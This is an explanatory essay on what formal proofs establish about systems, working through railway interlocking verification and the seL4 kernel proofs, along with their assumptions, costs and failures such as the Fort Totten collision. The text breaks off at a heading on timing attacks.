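# When Formal Assurance Works, and Whether AI Agents Can Meet Its Conditions

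## What a formal proof about a system establishes

Formal assurance is confidence in a system based on a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property. The systems are mostly computer programs and the machines they control, such as railway signals, flight-control computers, the core of an operating system, or the rules that decide who may read a file in a data centre. The proofs come from formal methods, a branch of computer science dating from the 1960s. Engineers now want similar proofs about AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls, such as running a program or sending an email. Whether engineers can get such proofs depends on what a proof requires of a system and how much it leaves unproved.

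The usual alternative is testing. *seL4*, a paper on the proof of an operating-system kernel, gives a small example of what tests can miss. A fragment of code compares two whole numbers, x and y, and divides the smaller by the larger. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, together run every line and take every branch without an error. Yet the code divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. Any competent tester would think of these inputs, but in a program of ten thousand lines nobody can be sure of having thought of them all, whereas a proof covers every input.

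### The four parts of a proof

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim that a proof establishes as

E, M ⊨ P

which reads: the system M, together with its environment E, satisfies the property P. M is a model of the system, i.e. a precise description of how it behaves. E holds the environment assumptions, the statements about the world outside the system that the proof takes for granted. P is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do or never do. The sign ⊨ ("satisfies") stands for what the fourth part, the reasoning, has to establish. In one of Wing's examples M is the code that drives a device and E is a model of the operating system around it.

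Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same arrangement as a procedure. A verifier takes the system, the environment and the property as inputs and determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it does not, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. The environment need not be predictable. Engineers commonly let the modelled environment do anything within stated limits, including things the real one would never do, so that the proof covers the worst case, but they have to know what those limits are. A closed world is a setting in which the model lists everything that can affect the property.

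### Two signals and a sensor

In one example, trains run in both directions on a stretch of single track. A signal at the west end admits eastbound trains, one at the east end admits westbound trains, and a sensor reads "free" or "occupied". Each of these three elements has two values, so the model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Together they form the state space, the set of all situations the modelled system can be in.

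| State | West signal | East signal | Sensor | Can the system reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | red | free | yes (start) |
| 2 | red | red | occupied | yes |
| 3 | green | red | free | yes |
| 4 | green | red | occupied | no |
| 5 | red | green | free | yes |
| 6 | red | green | occupied | no |
| 7 | green | green | free | no |
| 8 | green | green | occupied | no |

The controller can turn a signal green only while the sensor reads "free" and the other signal is red. A green signal may go back to red at any time. The sensor reading may also change at any time, and when it changes to "occupied", any green signal turns red in the same step.

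The specification is that the two signals are never green together, which excludes states 7 and 8. The proof shows that this is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. At the start, both signals are red. Suppose that at some moment at most one signal is green. The only step that turns a signal green requires the other to be red, so afterwards exactly one is green. Every other step leaves each signal unchanged or turns it red. The system therefore never reaches state 7 or 8, however long it runs and in whatever order the trains arrive.

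The specification covers only signals, but passengers care about trains. One can prove that two trains are never on the stretch together if one also assumes that drivers stop at red, that the sensor reads "free" only when the track is empty, and that only one signal changes at a time. The last assumption is less obvious, but without it, two separate controllers could check each other's signal at the same instant, both read red, and both switch to green.

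Suppose an eastbound train enters on green. The sensor reads "occupied" and the west signal turns red. Then the sensor develops a fault and reads "free" while the train is still on the track. This returns the controller to state 1, where its rule permits the east signal to turn green, and a westbound train enters head-on toward the first. The two signals were never green at the same time, so the proved property held throughout. The theorem about the trains also still holds, because it covers only what happens if the sensor is right.

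A fault of this kind led to a collision on 22 June 2009, when a Washington Metrorail train ran into the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station and nine people died. The line detected trains with track circuits. In a track circuit, a transmitter feeds an electrical signal into the rails at one end of a section, and the section counts as vacant if the signal arrives at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the section then counts as occupied. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the circuit modules had begun to oscillate and produced a spurious signal that looked like a valid one. The control system stopped detecting the stationary train and sent the train behind it a speed command of 55 mph. These trains were following each other, whereas those in the toy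 example meet head-on, but the same assumption failed in both cases.

In the paper *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) distinguish a proof, which is a deduction about a model, from the claim that a system is secure, which is an empirical claim about the world. An observation cannot refute a sound proof; it can only show that the world differs from the model. For instance, proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it, but the row-hammer attack changes cells without writing to them. On this view, a proof reduces the number of things to worry about. If the reasoning is sound, doubt remains only about the assumptions and the specification, so reviewers can focus on those.

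### How the reasoning is done

Model checking automatically searches a model's states for a violation of a property. On the toy track, a model checker would start in state 1, follow every permitted step, collect states 1, 2, 3 and 5, and stop when it found no new states. If an engineer had forgotten the words "and the other signal is red", it would return a two-step counterexample in which the west signal turns green and then the east signal does. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis credit much of the method's success in industry to its automation and to the counterexamples, which engineers use for debugging.

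Large systems are hard to check because every additional two-valued element doubles the number of states. Twenty elements give about a million states, which Emerson and colleagues regard as few enough to list individually. A hundred give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, and a computer examining a billion states per second would need some 40 trillion years to go through them. Model checkers reduce the problem by representing sets of states with compact formulas ("west signal red" covers half of all states) and by abstraction, which leaves out detail that has no bearing on the property. These methods have made some astronomically large systems checkable, but they do not remove the problem in the worst case. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a well-known obstacle in railway work, where a real interlocking has many more than three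 elements.

Theorem proving means building a logical proof that software checks step by step. The argument about the invariant above is a small example. It never listed the states, and it would work for a line with any number of such stretches. Because a proof doesn't have to list states, theorem proving can cover infinitely many of them. It takes more work, since somebody has to find the argument. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a prover in which people construct and guide the proof. The prover itself might contain a mistake, but the team answers that the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small, and that a programmer could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines.

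An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. To prove a claim, one asks the solver for a case in which the claim is false. For the toy track, that would be a case in which at most one signal is green, the controller takes a step that its rule permits, and both signals are green afterwards. No such case exists, so the claim is proved. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to these solvers, shows why the result still depends on the model. In its example, a search routine adds two positions in a list, each equal to 2³⁰. The sum should be 2³¹, but a 32-bit machine integer goes no higher than 2³¹ − 1, so the machine treats the sum as a large negative number and the routine looks outside the list. A solver finds this error only if it reasons about 32-bit integers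 instead of ideal ones.

Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it, usually for a limited class of errors such as overflow or reading past the end of a list. It requires less of its users than the other techniques, and it works on a code library regardless of what will call it. Microsoft found several overflow bugs in its own code by connecting an analyser, PREfix, to the SMT solver Z3. Static analysis proves that an error is absent if the analyser accounts for every possible execution; otherwise it is only a good way to find bugs.

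Large projects describe a system at several levels of detail and connect the descriptions by refinement, a proof that a more detailed description allows only behaviour that the more abstract one permits. The rule for the toy track does not specify which signal turns green when trains are waiting at both ends. A program that always serves the longest-waiting train makes a choice that the rule permits, so it refines the rule and inherits the invariant. In seL4, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, and a more detailed layer fixes the order of priority. A program that keeps both signals red for ever also refines the toy rule, because the toy specification contains only safety properties. Emerson and colleagues distinguish these ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties ("something good happens").

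### What stays outside the proof

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not proved. For the toy track, it includes the sensor, the wiring of the lamps, and the compiler that turns the controller's program into machine code. It also includes the specification. As Wing notes, anyone proving E, M ⊨ P has to assume that E and P are correct. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on machine-checked software repairs, treats such points of trust as normal for verified systems, including kernels and compilers.

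A specification can let a fault through, as a recent project shows. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language built for proof. The prover proved 49,280 proof obligations, the small claims into which such a tool divides its work. One component implemented SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and the agent that wrote it had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every obligation passed because none concerned the order of the fields. The opening exchange with another SSH program also appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed.

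Specifications that people have reviewed can also be wrong. An audit in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, found 38 defective specifications in 9 of its 43 released tasks. Three of them stated that an operation on two bit strings preserves the length of the first, but omitted the condition that the strings be equally long.

### Success, failure and five questions

A formal proof succeeds as assurance when the system goes into use, people rely on the proved property, and the property holds in service. It fails when the system never reaches its users, when the property turns out to be false of the running system, or when a wrong specification or a broken assumption allows the kind of harm the proof was meant to exclude. Murray and van Oorschot point out that attempting a proof often exposes flaws, even if nobody finishes it. That is a real benefit, but this measure doesn't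 count it because it gives the system's users nothing to rely on. A property can also seem to hold in service because nobody has noticed it failing. The Fort Totten investigation found that a track circuit near another station, Rosslyn, had shown the same disturbance in records going back to 1988, but it attracted attention only in 2005, after two near-collisions.

Five questions bring out how the cases differ.

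- Who wrote the specification? It may come from a long-established rule book, from the customer, or from whoever wrote the code. In Philipp's project an AI agent wrote it and a human reviewed it.
- What bounds the environment? Seshia and colleagues observe that in the traditional successes, device drivers for example, the interface between system and environment was well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables.
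- How large is the state space, and does abstraction bring it within reach?
- What does a change cost? A third signal on the toy track would double the states to 16 and add new steps, each of which has to preserve the invariant. In real software, Murray and van Oorschot warn, changing one line can invalidate large amounts of formal reasoning.
- What happens when an assumption breaks? Some systems have a safe state, a condition they can always fall back to without causing harm, such as a stopped train. A track circuit whose signal dies reads "occupied", and the trains behind it stop. At Fort Totten the fault produced a signal instead of losing one, and the fallback never came into play.

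## Railway interlocking and driverless metros

Railways have used formal proofs since the late 1980s. *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems* (ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi, 2025) ranks railways far ahead of other fields in reported successes. Most of the proofs concern interlockings, which set routes through stations and junctions, and train control systems, which keep trains apart and within the speed limit. In some metros, train control systems do this without a driver.

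### What an interlocking does

The toy track in the previous section had only signals and a sensor. Stations also have points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, so trains can derail as well as collide. An interlocking guards against both by keeping a signal closed until the path beyond it is safe. The first interlockings, from 1843, were mechanical. According to ter Beek and colleagues, relays followed in 1929 and computers in 1978, and some relay systems are still in service.

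A route is a path from one signal to the next signal facing the same way. Many interlockings work from an interlocking table, which lists every route and the conditions for using it. *Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release* (Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2017) gives part of the table for a small station with two sets of points, t11 and t13. Labels beginning with "mb" stand for signals.

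| | Route 1a | Route 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | mb10 to mb13 | mb20 to mb11 |
| Track sections | t10, t11, t12 | t11, t10 |
| Points | t11 straight, t13 diverging | t11 diverging |
| Signals to hold closed | mb11, mb12, mb20 | mb10, mb12 |
| Conflicting routes | 7 and eight others | 1a and six others |

When a signaller requests route 1a, the interlocking checks that t10, t11 and t12 are empty and that no conflicting route is in use. It then closes the protecting signals and commands the points to move. It locks the route and opens the signal at mb10 only after the points and signals have reported their new positions. It closes that signal as soon as a train enters, and releases the route when the train has finished with it. In *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024) describe this as an elaborate form of mutual exclusion, which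 in computing means letting only one user at a time hold a shared resource, in this case a piece of track.

### From a station plan to a proof

Every station has its own layout, but the signalling rules are the same across a network, so engineers can formalise the rules once and use a program to adapt them to each station. One rule in James, Moller and Roggenbach's *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs* is that, of any two routes sharing a track segment, at most one may be set to "proceed". The program applies this rule to each pair of routes at the station, producing statements such as "if segment 54 belongs to both route 26 and route 27, those two routes are not both set". The track plan shows whether the segment belongs to both routes, and the rest of the statement refers to variables in the interlocking's own program, so a solver can check whether the statement holds.

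Vu and colleagues automated the steps from track layout to proof for Denmark's new interlockings. An engineer enters the layout, and a tool can generate the interlocking table from it. A checker then looks for errors in the table. For instance, if route 7 is missing from the conflicts of route 1a, it reports that the two routes share sections t10 and t11. One generator combines the station's data with a generic model of how interlockings, points and trains behave. Another produces the properties to prove, namely that no two trains are ever on the same section and that no train ever crosses points lying the wrong way. The model allows requests for any route at any time, so the proof doesn't depend on the timetable. An SMT solver checks the properties by k-induction.

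### k-induction on two routes

k-induction extends the invariant argument used for the toy track. A simplified version of routes 1a and 7 shows how. Each route is free, preparing (its points are moving) or locked (its signal may open). A route can start preparing only while the other is free. It can go from preparing to locked at any time, and from locked back to free once its train has left. The property to prove is that the two routes are never both locked. In what follows, (locked, preparing) means that 1a is locked and 7 is preparing.

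Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. The starting state, (free, free), has the property. The solver then searches for a state that has the property but can lead in one step to a state that doesn't, and it finds (locked, preparing). Only one route is locked there, but route 7 can finish preparing, which gives (locked, locked). This is a false alarm, because a route can start preparing only when the other is free, so the interlocking can never reach (locked, preparing). The solver still finds this state because it considers every state that has the property, reachable or not.

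For k = 2, the solver looks for two consecutive states with the property, followed by one without it. It finds (preparing, preparing), then (locked, preparing), then (locked, locked), which is another false alarm. For k = 3, it would also need a state that leads to (preparing, preparing). None exists, so three good states in a row are never followed by a bad one. The solver must still check the first three states of every run. These are (free, free), (preparing, free) and (locked, free), or the same with the routes exchanged, and all have the property. This completes the proof without listing all the states the interlocking can reach.

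The alternative is to strengthen the property. If one adds the claim that at least one of the two routes is always free, (locked, preparing) is ruled out and ordinary induction succeeds. Vu and colleagues chose this option because raising k slowed their solver severely, but somebody has to find the extra claim, and the work this takes varies a good deal. In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026), 21 of 25 safety properties of a railway controller passed ordinary induction, and the researchers extended the other four by hand. At the signalling company Siemens Mobility, James and colleagues could not decide 35–40% of the properties, because induction failed and a search from the starting state found no violation within a practicable number of steps. A newer algorithm, IC3, later decided all of them in less than a second each.

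### Why large stations became manageable

Early model checkers could not handle large stations, so in the 1990s researchers verified small networks or fragments of larger ones. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a later study that measured the limits of two widely used tools: NuSMV, which represents sets of states by formulas, and SPIN, which visits states one by one. Both could handle only small networks.

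However, the safety of a route rarely depends on what a train is doing at the far end of the station, so a tool can remove every part of the model that cannot affect the property being checked. James and colleagues did this with programs in Ladder Logic, a language for industrial controllers whose lines are called rungs. The average number of rungs fell from 331 to 60 for one small interlocking and from 238 to 25 for another. Their later tool checks about 350 signalling principles on interlockings of up to 12,000 rungs in about two hours each, and it has found mistakes that Siemens Mobility believes testing could not detect.

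Another method, described by Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori (2023) in *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, is to cut the network itself into parts, add border signals at each cut and verify each part separately. An earlier theorem justifies this by showing that the whole network is safe if all its parts are safe, provided that no route crosses more than one cut and no cut separates a protecting element from the track it protects. They designed the last two networks in the table to test the method.

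| Network | Time for the whole | Total time for the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Danish regional line, eight stations | 14,352 s | 5,383 s |
| Part of Florence's main station | 51,771 s | 20,948 s |
| Tramway line | 28,206 s | 160 s |
| Flying junction | 55,854 s | 370 s |

The savings are greatest where many routes can be in use at once without conflict. If the trains on each of two unrelated routes can be in 100 situations, a joint model has to cover 10,000 combinations, while two separate models cover 200 situations in total. Cutting helps much less when the complexity is concentrated in one place. On the Danish line, a single station, Køge, took 5,170 of the 5,383 seconds.

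### Line 14 and the B method

The methods described so far examine existing interlocking designs. Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method produces the software and its proof together. It grew out of SACEM, a speed protection system for the RER A suburban line in Paris and the first safety-critical control software on French railways. The Paris transport operator, RATP, and its partners did not know how to validate such software. Abrial proposed formalising the specification, which exposed major safety problems that other checks had missed. RATP then asked for the B method on Métro Line 14, its first fully automated line.

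Development in B starts from an abstract description with variables, an invariant and operations. At this level, an operation might give a train permission to move to some point short of the train ahead, without stating how to calculate that point. Successive refinements fill in the calculation and replace mathematical sets with data a computer can store, until the text uses only B0, a subset of B that leaves no choices open. A certified generator then translates the B0 text into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. At every level, a tool generates proof obligations for the invariant and the refinement.

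The Line 14 software locates the trains, supervises their speed, applies the brakes and communicates with the platform doors. Its development in B came to over 115,000 lines and 27,800 proof obligations. The prover handled more than 90% of the obligations automatically, and 8.1%, about 2,250, needed manual proof. For the safety-critical parts, these proofs replaced unit tests, which try out individual components on chosen inputs. The engineers kept the integration tests and the tests of the complete system.

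The software for the automated shuttle at Roissy airport was more than 50% larger than Line 14's, with 183,000 lines of B and 43,610 proof obligations. But only 3.3% of these obligations, about 1,440, needed manual proof, which was fewer than on Line 14.

Siemens adapted the framework from Line 14 for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway, where conditions were harder because trains that report their position by radio share the tracks with trains that lack the equipment. Semi-automatic refinement tools did much of the routine work. The Siemens team had expected the formal method to be an extra burden, but concluded that the total cost, from specification to certification, was lower than with conventional development.

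That is a supplier's judgement of its own project, and there is little other evidence to compare it with. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis for railways. It covered a protocol for handing trains over between control centres and estimated the benefits at five times the cost to the infrastructure managers, with passengers' time savings as the largest benefit. They also know of no published account of a railway project in which formal methods substantially failed, though they suspect that some abandoned pilot projects were such failures. The successes are real, but we can't infer much from them about how often attempts succeed.

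### Wrong data and real trains

In December 2019 a TGV from Paris to Rennes crossed a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. The train control system had displayed a permitted speed of 170. French investigators traced this to an error in the system's configuration data that nobody had caught during verification. Configuration data, such as speed limits, track layouts and route definitions, differ at every site, and a proof about the generic software assumes that they are correct.

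RATP used to check its data with programs that it had to redevelop for each new line. Its tool OVADO tests the data against rules written in the B language, so RATP can add a requirement by writing a new rule, without changing the checking engine. Siemens built a similar tool on ProB, a model checker for B. In a first trial on data containing three deliberate errors, the tool found all three and a real defect that manual review had missed. Data validation of this kind has since become standard practice on metros and main lines. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) presents an industrial pipeline for the European train control system and a blueprint for adding language models to it.

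Eriksson's *Use of Domain Theories in Applied Formal Methods* separates data that describe the physical track from data that follow from that description, such as the list of conflicting routes. A program can derive or prove the data that follow, but it can check the description of the track only for consistency. For example, if the data connect points 21 to track 1, they must also connect track 1 to points 21. A person still has to inspect the track to confirm that the rails are laid out as the data describe.

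Real trains raise a similar problem because the software works with calculated positions, which can differ from the trains' actual positions. Classical B can prove that a program conforms to its specification, but not that conforming to it keeps the trains apart. Event-B extends the method to whole systems, including their surroundings. For the Zone Controller, the trackside part of an Alstom metro system, engineers built models that relate each train's actual position to the protective envelope the software calculates around it. The models have to include the assumptions that connect the two, so people can examine them. Similar modelling for New York's Flushing Line revealed assumptions about how subsystems behave, which the modellers passed on to the people responsible. They reused much of the model for a second New York line, even though its interlocking was different.

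The Danish proofs rest on assumptions of this kind. Vu and colleagues assume that trains stop at closed signals, do not reverse, do not come apart, and never skip a section of track. They justify the first two by citing the onboard computers, which brake a train that exceeds its permission to move. They also leave failures of train detection out of the model, because they consider the new axle counters far more reliable than track circuits. The counters may well be more reliable, but the assumption that train detection works is the one that failed at Fort Totten.

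### SafeCap on British main lines

The SafeCap project checks interlocking programs against 55 established signalling principles instead of trying to prove that trains cannot collide. One principle requires the track over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking commands the points to move. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, by SafeCap's developers Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022), describes verifying the absence of collisions in the strict sense as "almost hopeless", because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and railways deliberately let one train run up to another to couple. Checking the principles proves less than ruling out collisions would, but it needs fewer assumptions about how people drive.

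SafeCap treats each principle as an invariant and checks whether every possible update of the program preserves it. A typical interlocking has about 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, but only about 10,000 possible updates. With around 50 invariants, that makes roughly 500,000 small claims to check, a number that grows in proportion to the size of the system. The longest of three recent runs took 265 seconds. As with ordinary induction on routes 1a and 7, some reported violations cannot occur in practice. The developers still list many of these as vulnerabilities, because a later change to seemingly unrelated data could make them possible.

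In two years the team used SafeCap to verify 26 interlockings on British main lines. Six were trials, in which SafeCap found known errors in minutes, where manual checking would take weeks. The other 20 were live commercial projects. SafeCap's role was advisory, and engineers still did all the usual manual checks and tests. The team was preparing a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, so that signalling suppliers could decide whether to let SafeCap replace some of those checks and tests.

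By 2023, SafeCap had formal approval for use on the UK railway and had been used in a large number of commercial projects (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *The SafeCap trajectory*). *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) formalises the tool's rules of inference in the proof assistant Coq, which addresses the worry that the tool itself might reason wrongly. According to *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), SafeCap covers only some of the checks on a site's configuration, and those are only some of the checks on the whole signalling system.

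### What the railway already had

Much of what made these proofs possible existed before anyone attempted them. The specifications came from written signalling rules, so the people who program and verify an interlocking don't have to decide what "safe" means. Iliasov and colleagues justify those rules by expert review and two centuries of operating experience, in which accidents showed where a rule was missing.

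Railways also control the environment their trains run in. Trains stay on rails, and detectors report which sections they occupy. Driverless metros typically run in a closed environment, where platform doors keep people off the track. On main lines, level crossings let road vehicles onto the track and need their own protection. Newer designs give up some of this control. The most advanced form of the European train control system replaces trackside detectors with position reports from each train. According to ter Beek and colleagues, it has not yet been deployed because a train's exact position is hard to determine. Satellite positioning gives only a statistical bound on the error, so the proof has to be about probabilities.

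A railway also has a safe state, which is a stopped train. If the interlocking cannot confirm the position of the points, the signal stays red and the train waits. Designers can therefore respond to almost any doubt by stopping the train, and the proof does not have to show that the system will keep running through every fault.

The industry also had standards that gave companies a reason to pay for proofs. The European standard EN 50128, first issued in 2001, strongly recommended formal methods mainly for software at the two highest of its four safety levels. Its 2023 successor, EN 50716, strongly recommends formal proof at all four. The strictest permitted rate of dangerous failures is about one per 10⁹ hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years. No one could test a single installation long enough to confirm that rate.

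## The seL4 operating-system kernel

The Danish railway proofs assume that trains stop at closed signals. Programs on a computer can't be trusted in the same way, because some contain bugs and attackers may have written others. seL4 is an operating-system kernel built to keep such programs apart. In 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code follows its specification. Later proofs established that it isolates programs from one another whatever they do.

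### A small kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the machine from its mistakes. In Linux and other mainstream systems, it includes device drivers, file systems and network code. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimates in a 2026 overview, also titled *seL4*, that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of faults, even if code quality has improved since engineers worked out that rate.

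A microkernel contains only the code that needs privileged mode. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, each in its own region of memory. seL4 is a microkernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code. It switches between programs, controls which memory each can reach, passes messages between them and delivers interrupts, which are signals from hardware devices. If a file system fails, it can damage only what it had access to. seL4's whitepaper cites a study in which the same research group examined known critical attacks on Linux and found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

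### Capabilities

A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and carries rights to it, such as reading or sending. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so programs cannot forge them. A program can refer to an object only through a capability it holds. The program can give another program a copy with the same rights or fewer, and revoke that copy later.

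Suppose program A has a capability to send messages on a channel, and program B has one to receive them. A can then change its own data, fill B's message buffer and wake B up, but it cannot change anything else in B.

Most operating systems instead attach to each object a list of who may use it. Heiser points out that this allows "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program tricks a more privileged one into acting for it. For example, a backup service may have permission to write to every file. If a user asks it to save a copy over a file the user may not change, the system checks the service's permission, not the user's, and allows the write. With capabilities, the user would have to give the service a capability for the target file, which the user doesn't have.

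seL4 manages memory in the same way. At start-up it gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which shares them out. Any program that asks the kernel for a new object must supply the memory for it, so the kernel cannot run out, and one program cannot use up another's share. This also made the proof easier. The team only had to prove that the mechanism works, and left it to ordinary programs to decide who gets how much.

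### Designing the kernel for its proof

The team developed the kernel and the proof together. Operating-system developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes side effects explicit. The prototype ran real programs on a simulator, and the proof team imported it into the prover Isabelle/HOL. The developers then rewrote it by hand in C to make it fast.

The parts of a kernel share a lot of data, which makes proofs take more work. For example, the scheduler keeps its queues as linked lists, and the proof relies on the invariant that every link points to the right place. Any code that writes to memory might break a link, so the team had to prove that the entire kernel preserves the invariant. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Splitting a system into modules reduces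 the effort, but the functions of a minimal kernel depend on each other too closely to split well.

Concurrency would have added many more cases, so the team verified the kernel for a single processor core and switched interrupts off while kernel code runs. Slow operations, such as deleting a large object, contain a few points where the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. Device drivers run outside the kernel, except for a simple timer. The programmers also avoided some C features, including "goto" statements and calls through function pointers.

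### From specification to machine code

The original proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call does, the executable specification (taken from the Haskell prototype) defines how the kernel does it, and the C code is the compiler's input. All three record which capabilities derive from which others. The abstract specification represents this record as a tree, the executable specification as a linked list, and the C code as memory addresses and packed bits.

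If M<sub>A</sub>, M<sub>E</sub> and M<sub>C</sub> are the kernel as each of these describes it, the team proved that M<sub>E</sub> refines M<sub>A</sub> and that M<sub>C</sub> refines M<sub>E</sub>. It follows that M<sub>C</sub> refines M<sub>A</sub>. Each proof uses a relation R between a state σ of the more abstract machine and a state s of the more detailed one, and shows for every possible step that

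if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

For the capability record, R(σ, s) means that the list in s represents the tree in σ. When the detailed machine removes an entry from the list, the proof must show that the abstract specification allows a corresponding step, after which the new list represents the new tree. Since this holds for every step, the correspondence holds for whole runs.

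In the first of the two refinements, 80% of the effort went into invariants. One of them is that every object in use has a capability in the record. With this and related invariants, the kernel can use a quick local comparison, rather than a search of the whole system, to check whether anything still refers to a piece of memory.

The compiler, GCC, is far larger than seL4 and could introduce a bug or a planted back door, so a further proof compares the compiled machine code with the C code. A set of tools translates both into a common language, using a formal model of the processor's instructions to translate the machine code. The tools then pass corresponding pieces to SMT solvers, which try to prove that the pieces behave identically. No method can decide whether any two programs behave identically, but compilers are predictable enough for this approach to work here. The comparison uses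 the same formal reading of the C code as the refinement proof, so it also deals with ambiguities in the C language. The team completed this proof first for a 32-bit Arm processor and then, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design.

### Isolation for arbitrary programs

Because a specification can itself be wrong, the team also proved security theorems about the kernel's specification, which carry over to the code. They start from a policy that lists what each component of a system may do to the others, such as read their data or send them messages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the main ones:

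- Authority confinement: no component ever gains a right that the policy does not give it.
- Integrity: no component can modify data that the policy does not allow it to modify.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another's data without permission.

These theorems assume nothing about the code inside the components. The proof models a running program as something that can arbitrarily change any memory it has access to. It therefore covers all programs, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", in the words of the original *seL4* paper.

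A program running on seL4 has only two ways to affect anything outside itself. It can write to memory, where the hardware blocks every address that the kernel has not opened to it, or it can call the kernel, which checks its capabilities. The proof covers how the kernel handles both, so nobody has to know what the program is trying to do. However, the theorems don't restrict what a program does with the rights it has, so a program with the right to send messages can send false ones.

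### What the proof cost

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof had 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts this at 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years including the proof, twice the estimate for a conventional kernel without any assurance.

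The first refinement led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs. The second found 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16. Most of the 160 were simple slips, such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The cost of changing the kernel afterwards depended less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it affected.

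| Change | Work to build it | Work to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | not reported | low, roughly in proportion to its size |
| New call that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of capability for replies, under 5% of the code | not reported | about 1 person-year |

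The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, and the developers accept a change to the main version only if the proofs still hold or someone updates them. Some of this work now takes much less effort. In an abstract for the 2025 seL4 summit, Gerwin Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform had needed no proof work. AI may reduce the effort further. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

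### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the kernel that the proofs take on trust. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, the management of the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of boot code that bring the kernel into its initial state. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its formal model predicts.

Some devices, such as network cards, write to memory directly, bypassing the protection that applies to programs. A faulty driver could make such a device overwrite the kernel, so the guarantee holds only if someone verifies these drivers too. Many processors have a separate unit (an IOMMU) that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions covered it as of May 2026.

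The security theorems also depend on how engineers set the system up. A real system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and a single wrong capability could connect two components that should be separate. The CAmkES tool generates the set-up from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the set-up adds no other connections. There is also a proof for the program that creates the objects at start-up, though in 2018 it covered only a detailed model of the program.

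Another gap is between the specification and the reference manual, which people rely on when they write programs for seL4. Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved that the specification has all the properties the manual describes. For instance, one call makes a program wait for a signal from another program. The kernel can handle any number of unrelated events before the signal arrives, and a proof about the waiting program must show that none of them changed anything the program relies on. Sison's group had almost completed such proofs for a few cases.

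Despite these gaps, the seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. Its developers did find small defects in every category of unverified code, including the boot code, and in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version. These are the project's own reports, but testing and use kept exposing defects in the unverified code, so a lack of searching is unlikely to be the only reason none were found in the verified code.

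### Spectre and other timing attacks

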